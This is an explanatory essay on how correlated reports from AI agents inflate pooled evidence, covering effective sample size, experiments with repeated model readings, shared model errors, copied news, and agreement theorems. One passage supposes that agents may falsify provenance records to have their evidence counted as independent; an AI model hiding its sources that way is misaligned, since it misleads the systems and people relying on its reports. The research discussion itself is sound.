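Agents often answer yes or no instead of giving an estimate with normally distributed error. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates what these answers are worth in a simple case. Three agents report what one source says, but the source can be wrong and the agents can misreport it. The paper adjusts these two error rates so that each report is right 65% of the time, whatever the correlation between reports. Three agreeing reports are then worth 1.70 independent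 ones at a correlation of 0.3, and 1.27 at 0.6. The formula for normal errors gives 1.88 and 1.36, so it slightly overstates the evidence here. Starting from a prior of 0.5, three agreeing reports should raise the probability to 0.86 if they are independent, but only to 0.74 at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.69 at 0.6.

If the three reports split two to one, together they provide exactly as much evidence for the majority's answer as one report would, at every correlation below 1. The dissenting report cancels one of the other two, whether or not they came from the same source. So in this case, someone who mistakes the reports for independent ones misjudges the evidence only when all three agree.

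### Votes on shared evidence

Condorcet's theorem about majority votes applies only if the voters' errors are independent. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that most juries and many expert panels don't meet this condition. If you know that a defendant is guilty and hear that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, you would expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the evidence they all saw must be misleading. In Dietrich and List's model, the votes are independent only once the evidence is fixed. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, but the probability that the verdict is true approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case out of ten, for guilty and innocent defendants alike, and the prior is even, then a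 unanimous guilty vote from ten million jurors leaves the probability of guilt at 0.9, so a court that required 0.95 could never convict.

The effective number of reports isn't enough to work out this limit. According to *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the formula for the effective number is exact for yes-or-no votes if every pair of voters has the same correlation, but it gives the variance of the share of voters who are right. How often the majority is right depends on what causes the correlation. In *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), voters sometimes all copy a single vote and otherwise vote independently. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time and they all copy one vote half the time, which makes the correlation 0.5. A large majority is then right 70% of the time when they copy and almost always when they don't, or about 85% of the time overall. Now suppose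 the voters have the same accuracy and correlation, but because they all read one body of evidence. The evidence then has to point the right way 76% of the time, with each voter reading it correctly 88% of the time, and no majority can be right more than 76% of the time. In both cases, the effective number approaches 2 as the number of voters grows.

### When a further report adds nothing

Bara gives a definition that works for any kind of report. Let Θ be the unknown truth, R the reports that a system has already taken into account, and Z a further report. Z adds nothing if

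I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. With an even prior, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no claim is 1 bit. A first report that is right 70% of the time removes 0.119 bits. A second such report removes another 0.100 bits if it is independent and none if it is a copy.

Bara calls a report of this kind an epistemic Sybil extension, after the Sybil attack in computer security, where one participant poses as many. An agent can produce one without any intent to attack, by honestly summarising a report the system already has and adding nothing else. The wording of a report doesn't affect how much it adds, so a long restatement that looks original can add nothing, and a report from a separate source can add a lot even if it matches an earlier one word for word. What a report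 adds also depends on what is already in R, so a summary is informative to a system that never received the original.

An original source from which one or more reports descend is called an evidence root. If a set of reports Y comes only from evidence E, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E).

If agents' reports draw only on one document, together they can't contain more information about the truth than the document does, however many agents summarise, translate or argue about it. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Drawing only on the document is a strict condition for language models, because a model told to paraphrase it may correct a figure using something it learned in training, which makes its training another source.

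It would be wrong to conclude that a system should always count a document once and ignore all later readings. A single reader may miss something or get a sum wrong, and further readers can average the mistake away. In Bara's model, the document differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reading adds its own independent error with variance ν². The average of m readings then has error variance

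σ² + ν²/m.

More readings shrink the second term but not the first. This is a case of Clemen and Winkler's formula, with r equal to σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of each report's error variance that comes from the document. If the document accounts for a third of the variance, even unlimited readings provide only as much evidence as three independent reports. The limit is lower if the agents tend to misread the document in the same way, because when their reading errors have correlation γ, a variance of γν² also remains however many agents read it.

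### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies, so it couldn't know the answers from training. Each memo gave one part of the revenue outright, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, and the model had to work out the total. True revenues averaged 500, and each memo's total differed from the true revenue by a random error with a standard deviation of 50. The model's own reading errors were larger, with a standard deviation of about 71 on a separate set of 100 companies.

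A naive rule then combined the model's reports as if they were independent, and gave an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Across 300 companies, the interval contained it 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. With 32 reports, the rule's typical error was 5.5 times the standard deviation it gave. A second rule accounted for the reports all coming from one memo, and its intervals contained the true revenue between 85.0% and 94.0% of the time.

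To test whether the number of reports was the cause, Bara kept it at sixteen and varied the number of memos. When all sixteen reports came from one memo, the naive rule's intervals contained the truth 40.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the rule that took their origin into account. When each report came from a separate memo with its own error, both rules reached 92.7%.

The better-informed rule was still somewhat overconfident, because it assumed that the errors in different readings were independent. If they were, the error variance of the average should have fallen from 7,627 with one reading to 2,678 with 32. It actually fell from 9,177 to 7,510. The model was making many of the same mistakes each time, and Bara estimated the correlation between its reading errors at 0.72. Once the rule accounted for this correlation, its intervals contained the truth between 94.0% and 95.3% of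 the time. Bara decided to test this correction only after seeing the simpler rule fail, but estimated the correlation entirely from the separate 100 companies, so the improvement did not come just from fitting the test data.

With these estimates, the total correlation between two reports on one memo is about 0.81, and the 32 reports provide as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. If the reading errors had been independent, the 32 reports would have provided as much evidence as about 2.8 independent ones.

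These figures come from one small model doing one kind of invented task, and much of its reading error was bad arithmetic. A more capable model would make fewer such errors, so repeat readings would add even less, and they would add nothing if it read every memo perfectly.

Bara also tried to recover the reports' origins from their text. The method turns each report's written rationale into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), groups similar embeddings into clusters, and counts each cluster as one report. In 200 further companies, Bara separately varied whether four reports came from one memo or four, and whether their rationales used similar or different vocabulary. Changing the vocabulary changed the average number of clusters by 1.425, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. No setting of the method's similarity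 threshold avoided both merging reports with different origins and splitting reports with the same one. Even at the best setting, the worse of these two error rates was 85%.

That result counts less against the method than it seems to. A program wrote the rationales from fixed templates without using the model's estimate or reasoning, so the text contained almost no clues about which memo a report came from. The test shows that wording alone can make this method err, including by treating four readings of one memo as separate evidence, but not how often that happens when agents write their own rationales, which may include a distinctive figure or repeat a source's typo.

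### What a provenance record can establish

If a system can't rely on the text, it needs a provenance record that lists the evidence roots and earlier messages each report drew on. If the record shows that an agent saw only reports the system has already counted, and the agent had no other information about the question, then its report should not change the posterior. If the record shows that two reports share a root, the system can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios.

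But a record of shared roots doesn't show how strong the dependence is. Bara's better-informed rule took into account exactly which memo each report came from, and it was still overconfident until it also had an estimate of how often the readings went wrong together. Separate roots don't prove independence either. Two datasets may sample the same unusual population, and two articles may both rely on a press release that neither mentions. Even when the record is accurate, the documents it lists may be false.

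Agents may also have reasons to falsify the record, since a system that gives more weight to independent evidence rewards any agent that hides where its evidence came from. Others may have good reasons for secrecy, like a journalist who wants to show that two reports come from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptography might let an agent prove that two reports have no root in common without revealing the roots, but leaves this for future work, along with the problem of giving agents an incentive to be honest about their sources.

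Engineers who combine position estimates from networks of vehicles and sensors have long had to work without a complete record. An estimate can travel through several vehicles and return to its sender as part of someone else's. *State Estimation* (2026) points out that combining an estimate with its own copy as if the two were independent halves the stated variance, although no one has learned anything. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a cautious alternative in 1997, called covariance intersection. For a single quantity, with two estimates of variance P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P is given by

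1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂,

where ω is a number between 0 and 1, chosen to make P small. (For independent estimates, one would add 1/P₁ and 1/P₂ at full weight.) Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, explain that the result never understates the error, however the estimates are correlated, provided that the original estimates don't understate theirs. The price is that it may ignore evidence. If the variances are 1 and 4, the best choice of ω is 1, which discards the second estimate altogether. The method gains more when the estimates have different strengths, for example when one vehicle knows a pedestrian's east–west position well and another knows the north–south position.

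For normal distributions, covariance intersection is the same as logarithmic pooling with weights ω and 1 − ω.

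## Are the reports of AI agents independent, and do agents notice when they are not?

Two agents that read separate documents can still make the same mistake, because they may run on the same model or on models trained on much of the same text. A provenance record doesn't reveal this. Researchers measure how often models make the same mistakes by comparing their errors on questions with known answers.

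### How far models err together

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

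In a regression on Helm, having the same developer adds about 2 percentage points to the rate at which two models' wrong answers match, and the rate rises by about 13 points if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, the same developer adds about 7 points, a shared base architecture about 8, and the same increase in both models' accuracy about 5. Part of the accuracy effect may come from the questions. Of the few questions a strong model still gets wrong, a larger share probably have a tempting wrong option or a mistaken official answer. If the official answer is mistaken, two models marked wrong for giving the same answer may both be right.

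These models, which include Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, are now several generations old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Some were old, like Cohere's Command R from August 2024, but others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, are much closer to the current frontier. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, answering 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% right. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

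The models' average accuracy was about 0.75. If fifteen voters had that accuracy and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it was better than picking a model at random, though worse than using the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen models guessing at random among the four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so this figure doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group as a whole "knows" the answers.

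Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared probabilities instead of choices. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, gave forecasts for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models, with a mean of 0.77. The correlations were almost the same without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with added noise.

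The correlation alone doesn't support this, because errors defined in this way are correlated even when forecasters share nothing. Everyone who was unsure turns out to have been too low if the question resolves as yes, and too high if it resolves as no. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each sees an independent report that is right 70% of the time. They forecast 0.7 or 0.3, and their errors average −0.42 when the claim is true and +0.42 when it is false. The covariance of their errors is 0.42², the variance is 0.21, and the correlation is 0.84, which is higher than Spiro's figure. Correlations computed separately for the questions that resolved as yes and as no would be more informative. Spiro's better evidence of a shared error is that all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts can't remove a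 bias they share.

Numerical estimates avoid this problem, since an estimate can match the truth exactly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities people can only estimate roughly, such as how much coffee was drunk at a conference. The answers came from 15 models with downloadable weights, including Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b and several Qwen models. These models are small or medium-sized and ran with their reasoning modes off, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems.

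They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

error = μ + c + u,

where μ is the model's overall bias, c is how far its typical answer to this question departs from that bias, and u is the chance variation of a single run. Averaging more runs shrinks only u, just as repeated readings of one memo in Bara's experiment couldn't remove the memo's own error. For the median model, c made up 91% of the variance in its errors, so averaging thirty runs reduced the error by just 1.7%. If the runs had been unbiased on each question, it would have fallen by 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, made the answers about four times as spread out but changed the team's error by only about 1%.

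Two answers from different models had an error correlation (c) of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. By the formula for the effective number of reports, thirty answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones at the lower correlation and 1.1 at the higher. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern explained only about 17% of the variance in c.

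### Why the outputs can't reveal a shared mistake

All these studies had an answer key. Without one, a system has only the agents' outputs, and *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves that those outputs can't distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one unless we make assumptions about the agents.

Suppose several AI reviewers screen papers, and their verdicts depend only on whether a paper looks sound to models of their kind. Call this appearance Z. Once Z is fixed, the verdicts carry no further information about whether the paper is good. Let η(Z) be the share of papers with that appearance that are good, for example 80% of those that look sound and 20% of those that don't. Any rule for combining the verdicts must then err at least as often as

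the average of min{η(Z), 1 − η(Z)},

which here is 20%, however many reviewers one adds.

Suppose instead that only 20% of the papers that look sound are good, and 80% of the others are. The reviewers see the same appearances, so they return the same verdicts and agree just as often. But a unanimous verdict is now right 20% of the time instead of 80%. No statistic computed from the verdicts can distinguish the two situations, because η doesn't affect the verdicts.

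Statisticians have methods for estimating each agent's error rate from agreement alone, including one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. These methods fit a hidden variable that explains the pattern of agreement. Chang and Zhang point out that this variable is assumed to be the truth but might be a shared appearance, and that the agents' outputs can't be used to tell which it is.

The remedy is to check some cases independently, including ones that the agents rejected. In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers together nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. So 60% of the nominations were good, but the reviewers may have missed anywhere from 0 to 800 good papers. Of the accepted papers that reviewer 3 didn't nominate, reviewer 1 alone found 30, reviewer 2 alone found 30, and both found only 6. If reviewers 1 and 2 found papers independently of each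 other, all three missed about 30 × 30/6, or 150, good papers. If those two tend to find the same papers, all three missed even more. Either way, the three reviewers found at most about 120 of 270 good papers, or 44%. Experts could instead read a random 192 of the 800 rejected papers, which would give the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence and no assumptions about the reviewers. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of agents.

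### Do models discount repeated reports?

Often a language model pools several reports by reading them and giving one answer. It may be able to tell that some of the reports have a common origin. Shao and colleagues tested whether models then give those reports the right weight.

Each of their 2,976 test cases had a hidden yes-or-no state and two sources that each produced three reports. Every report was right 65% of the time. The correlation between reports from the same source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt stated this correlation, the prior, and how the reports were generated, so every case had an exact posterior. The researchers measured a model's error as the average squared difference between its answer and that posterior. This equals the model's expected Brier score minus the lowest achievable expected score.

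Without any advice about double counting, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, current models running at low reasoning effort, came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but one or two cases each. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model running without reasoning, gave too much weight to sources whose reports agreed. At a correlation of 1, where three agreeing reports are worth one, it counted them as about 2.9. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, most often repeated the prior.

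The models were then told to use only each source's earliest report and "count it once", a common remedy for double counting. This rule is correct at a correlation of 1, but at a correlation of 0 the six reports are independent even though they carry only two source labels. If the prior is even and all six reports say yes, the odds should be (0.65/0.35)⁶, or about 41:1, which is a probability of 0.98. Counting each source once gives 0.78. The rule also does badly when a source's reports disagree, because the earliest report is in the minority a third of the time. Taking the majority of each source's reports would have done less than half as much harm.

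Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, so they had the same error as the rule. Haiku also mostly followed it. Without the instruction, Haiku's error grew as the reports became more correlated, while the rule's error shrank. The instruction therefore hurt Haiku when the reports were weakly correlated and helped it when they were strongly correlated.

| Correlation | Opus and Sol, with instruction | Haiku, without | Haiku, with | Improvement for Haiku |
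|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0441 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 | −0.0295 |
| 0.3 | 0.0230 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 | −0.0066 |
| 0.6 | 0.0123 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 | +0.0095 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 | +0.0302 |

Luna improved from 0.079 to 0.065 at a correlation of 0 but hardly followed the instruction, matching the rule's answer in only one of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the prior. Developers therefore learn little about whether such an instruction helps by checking only whether a model obeys it. A milder note, which told the models that copies add nothing but that separate reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it also helped Haiku much less at high correlations.

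The near-perfect scores came from cases where the prompt supplied every number. In a smaller follow-up, the prompt described the dependence only in words, on a four-step scale. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, down from all 998. Some loss was unavoidable because the models no longer had enough information to compute the exact answer.

A model can recognise that two reports share an origin and still give the second too much weight. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave models medical publications, some of which reported the same clinical trial. In each of three test cases, GPT-5.5 identified the independent publication in ten out of ten attempts when asked directly. When asked in separate calls to weigh the evidence, it gave too much weight to a second report of the same trial five times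 out of five. In later cases, telling it to group publications by study reduced this error from four times out of five to none. That instruction suits evidence with a clear common origin, which is also where Shao and colleagues found the count-once rule most useful.

### Copies in the news

Agents that search the web will often find copies of the same article. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many copies fell outside the sample. Most copies came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner, or syndication.

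The researchers then showed four models reports from invented outlets and asked them whether claims about invented people were true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they have one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
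| phi4 14B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Accepting one of these claims isn't in itself bad judgement, since the models had no other information about the people and accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Their mistake was changing their answers so much when copies arrived. Llama and phi4 went from rejecting most claims to accepting most of them, and the note about the common source made no significant difference to either. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims, so it was responding to the number of outlet names.

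Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but didn't count sources correctly either. Three copies of a report should count as much as one, and it accepted a single report 64% of the time. When given three copies with the note, it accepted nothing, not even true claims. It seems to have treated the note as a warning. All four models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and nobody has run this test on the models that did so well in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

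Removing the copies before the model reads them worked better than a note. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles, detected groups of copies, and showed the model one report from each group. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9%, while the share of truths it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama's acceptance of copied lies fell about as much, but its acceptance of truths fell by 10 points. Matching text caught none of the copies that a language model had reworded, so the researchers also tested whether a report contained names, dates or figures missing from an earlier one. This test caught about 90% of phi4's rewrites but only 17% of the reports that journalists had based on a common source, because journalists usually add their own details. Neither method can catch outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately.

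How a system divides text into records also changes how much weight a model gives it. In Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, four small models read the same 160 words from one document either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. Much of this effect remained when both versions had the same number of slots and the same length. A developer who cuts documents into chunks for retrieval may therefore unintentionally give long documents extra weight.

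Training can reduce the problem, but the system must be given a record of where reports came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on invented reports, with prompts that stated which reports passed on earlier ones. After ordinary training on the correct probabilities, eight relays of evidence already in the prompt still moved the models' log odds by about 1, enough to take a probability from 0.5 to 0.73. The researchers then added penalties for changing an answer when a report added nothing, and for changing it by the wrong amount when a report did add something. This cut the drift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new evidence.

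### Does it help to use different models?

If models make different mistakes, combining them should cancel some of the errors. When errors are independent, choosing a team is easy: Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that the best team of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model can be worth more than another strong one. For yes-or-no questions where the pattern of errors doesn't depend on the right answer, they show that adding model j to a team S provides

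I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S)

bits of new information, where Y is the truth, X stands for answers and E for errors. The first term is what the model's answer reveals about the truth on its own. The second subtracts its overlap with the team's answers, and the third adds back the overlap in errors. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time. An exact copy adds 0.28 − 1 + 0.72, which is zero, while an equally accurate model with independent errors adds 0.28 − 0.10 + 0, or 0.18 bits.

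Turkmen and colleagues chose teams by this measure, which they estimated from questions with known answers. Their teams beat teams of the most accurate models on medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, so these results too come from older systems. Adding models still reduces errors only up to a point. If every model is right 80% of the time and the hidden factors behind their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the team's error rate never falls below about 12%.

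Fortuna and Bertalanič's results are less encouraging. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of those models' single-model teams, a much bigger gain than from repeated runs of one model. But the mixed teams didn't reliably beat their best member. Of 4,928 possible mixtures of the 15 models, none was significantly better than a team of only the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Among the five-model teams, error depended almost entirely on how accurate the members were (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were (−0.10).

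The way the teams combined their answers may explain part of this difference. Every answer had equal weight in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study and in the vote on Colombian law, so weak models pulled the results down. Turkmen and colleagues used labelled questions to learn how the models' errors were correlated, and combined the answers based on that. Peng and colleagues' forecasting pairs also did much better with learned weights than with a plain average. A developer who has labelled questions can look for models that are about equally accurate but fail on different questions. Without labelled questions, the single best model is hard to beat, and choosing models from different companies gives only weak assurance that their errors will differ.

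When one model grades another, it helps somewhat if they come from different developers. Kim and colleagues found that when a judge's own answers served as the answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own developer, but it also appeared for other developers' models.

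Changing the model also does not correct for a misleading document that every agent reads, so the agents need different evidence. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ross and colleagues in which extra copies or paraphrases of a document hardly improved a model's answers, while a more varied set of documents improved them a lot.

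## Must rational agents who share their beliefs come to agree, and will they be right?

Agents can combine their probabilities without an outsider by telling each other what they think and revising until nobody changes their mind. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two rational agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Such agents therefore can't finish this process with different answers.

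Something is common knowledge between two agents when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. If the agents tell each other their probabilities and trust each other, those probabilities become common knowledge, although hearing them may cause both agents to revise. They may have seen quite different evidence, and they don't have to reveal any of it.

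### Why the posteriors must be equal

Aumann represents an agent's knowledge with a partition. Each way the world could be is a state, and two states belong to the same group, or cell, if the agent can't tell them apart. The agent knows only which cell contains the true state. Its posterior for a claim is the share of the cell's prior probability that belongs to states where the claim is true.

Suppose that Alice's posterior a and Bob's posterior b are common knowledge. Let M be the smallest set of states that contains the true state and consists both of whole cells of Alice's and of whole cells of Bob's. Alice can't rule out any state in her own cell, so she can't rule out any of Bob's cells that overlap it, and in those cells Bob can't rule out further cells of Alice's. M contains every state that such a chain can reach, so anything that is common knowledge must hold throughout M. Alice's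 posterior must therefore be a in each of her cells C inside M:

p(claim and C) = a × p(C).

Adding these equations over all her cells in M gives p(claim and M) = a × p(M). The same steps for Bob give p(claim and M) = b × p(M), so a and b are equal. Both are the probability of the claim given M, which is the probability someone would assign if they knew only what is common knowledge between the two.

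### A dialogue with nine states

Agents rarely begin with common knowledge of each other's posteriors, but they can reach it by talking. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982, and restate in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), that if there are finitely many states and two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their posteriors, those posteriors eventually stop changing and are then equal.

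*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) illustrates this with nine equally likely states. Alice's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and Bob's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The claim is true in states 3 and 4, and the true state is 1. Alice speaks first.

| Speaker | Announcement | Reason | States a listener can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/3 | The claim is true in one of the three states in {1,2,3} | 1 to 6, because in {7,8,9} she would have said 0 |
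| Bob | 1/2 | It is true in two of the four states in {1,2,3,4} | 1 to 4, because in 5 or 6 he would have said 0 |
| Alice | 1/3 | Her cell is still {1,2,3} | 1 to 3, because in state 4 she would now have said 1 |
| Bob | 1/3 | It is true in one of the three remaining states | 1 to 3 |

Alice announces 1/3 twice, but only the second announcement changes Bob's mind. Each could have predicted the other's first announcement. Bob knew that Alice was in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6} and would say 1/3 in either case, and Alice knew that Bob was in {1,2,3,4} and would say 1/2. But if the true state had been 4, Alice would at first have been unable to rule out 5 and 6, and she would have learned from Bob's 1/2 that the state was 4. When she repeats 1/3 instead, Bob learns that the state isn't 4.

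They reach the same probability they would have reached by comparing cells, since {1,2,3} and {1,2,3,4} overlap in {1,2,3}. The claim is false in state 1, but 1/3 is the probability their combined evidence supports.

Rational agents who share their beliefs can agree on a probability outside the range of those they first announced. Suppose Alice and Bob start from even odds, and each has an independent yes report from a source that is right 70% of the time. They both announce 0.7 at the same time. Although their announcements match, each learns that the other also has a yes report, so both move to 0.845, the same answer that multiplicative pooling gives.

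Apparent agreement can also last for several rounds and then shift. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a dialogue between two rational agents that runs 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. Each time an agent repeats 1/4, it reveals that it hasn't seen evidence that would settle the question, which rules out some states until 3/4 is the right answer. They also prove that any finite sequence of announcements could begin a rational dialogue, unless one agent announces 0 or 1 and the other doesn't immediately agree. So erratic probabilities in a single conversation don't show that the agents are reasoning badly.

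### How long agreement takes

The 1982 theorem guarantees that agents eventually agree, but not that they do so quickly. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) showed that two agents can agree within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, no matter how much evidence they have.

To see why, imagine a listener who shares the agents' prior and hears every announcement but has no evidence. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, call him Charlie. Charlie should always adopt the latest announcement, because the speaker knows everything he knows and more. Whenever a new announcement differs from the previous one, Charlie's expected squared error falls by the average squared difference. For a yes-or-no claim, his error starts at 0.25 or less and can't fall below zero, so over the whole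 conversation these average squared differences add up to at most 0.25. If the chance of a gap larger than ε stayed above δ for K announcements, they would add up to more than Kδε². So K can't exceed

1/(4δε²).

When ε and δ are both 0.1, the agents agree in this sense within about 250 announcements, no matter how much each has read.

Aaronson extends the result to N agents who send messages through a network. The bound grows by a factor of Nd², where d is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one agent to another. For ten agents, the factor is 10 if they all message each other directly, and 810 if they form a ring in which each messages only the next.

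Charlie's position also implies that an agent's reply should, on average, match the estimate it has just heard, which often doesn't happen in real conversations. In an example of Aaronson's, Bob gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice, having heard him, says 90%. Charlie now holds 90% too, and he can't expect his estimate to rise or fall on average. Over many exchanges like this one, Bob's next answer should therefore average 90%. He might say 85% or 95% on a given occasion, but agents who regularly meet halfway are not updating by Bayes' rule.

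Reaching agreement can take a lot of computation even when it takes few messages, because the agents need a prior over every possible state and must recalculate after each announcement. Aaronson gives a procedure for agents with limited computing power but concedes that it isn't practical. Its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1.

### When agreement leaves evidence unused

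A repeated announcement can still be informative, as Alice's was when she announced 1/3 a second time. But once the agents agree permanently, Charlie's probability never changes again, even if they still hold evidence they haven't revealed.

Suppose Alice sees one fair coin, Bob sees another, and the question is whether the coins match. Alice's probability is 1/2 whether her coin shows heads or tails, and so is Bob's. Announcing these probabilities reveals nothing about the coins, so both will keep saying 1/2 forever, although together they know the answer. Their Brier score is 0.25, the same as for agents with no evidence. If they shared what they saw, it would be 0. The agents are less confident than their combined evidence warrants, so this isn't false consensus. But their agreement doesn't mean they have used all their evidence.

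Real questions can have the same structure. Suppose a drug harms either people who carry a certain gene or people who don't. One agent knows which group it harms, and another knows whether a particular patient carries the gene, but neither can tell much about whether the drug will harm that patient without the other's information.

Frongillo and colleagues identify a condition that rules this out. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if learning one is worth no more to someone who already has the other. Write E for expected squared error given the evidence in brackets. The condition is

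E(Bob's) − E(both) ≤ E(neither) − E(Alice's).

The left side is the value of Alice's evidence to someone who already has Bob's, and the right side is its value to someone who has neither. For the coins, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0, so the inequality fails. For two independent reports that are each right 70% of the time, the left side is about 0.03 and the right side is 0.04, so it holds. Frongillo and colleagues require the inequality to hold both at the start and after any partial information about what each agent saw is revealed, since agents in a conversation share their evidence bit by bit. They call this stronger condition rectangle substitutes.

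Under this condition, agents who agree exactly must agree on the probability they would have reached by sharing everything. The guarantee for approximate agreement is much weaker. If the average squared gap between the agents is at most 4ε, then each agent's average squared distance from the fully informed probability is at most 10ε^(1/3). With a typical gap of 0.06, the bound on squared distance is about 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. To guarantee a typical distance of 0.1, the agents would have to agree to within about 0.00006. Agents may do far better than these worst-case figures, but the theorem doesn't justify treating rough agreement as accuracy.

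### Calibration in place of a common prior

The argument about Charlie uses the common prior only to ensure that each announcement is calibrated given the previous one. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) drops the common prior and assumes this calibration directly.

In the main example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss one patient after another, and both learn the outcome after each conversation. The model is conversation-calibrated if the claim under discussion is true in a fraction v of the cases where the doctor said v′ and the model replied v. The doctor's replies must meet the same condition. For example, when the doctor says 0.4 and a conversation-calibrated model replies 0.7, the claim is true in 70% of such cases. Over those cases, the doctor's 0.4 has an average squared error of 0.30 and the model's 0.7 has one of 0.21. The difference, 0.09,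 is the square of the gap between the two predictions.

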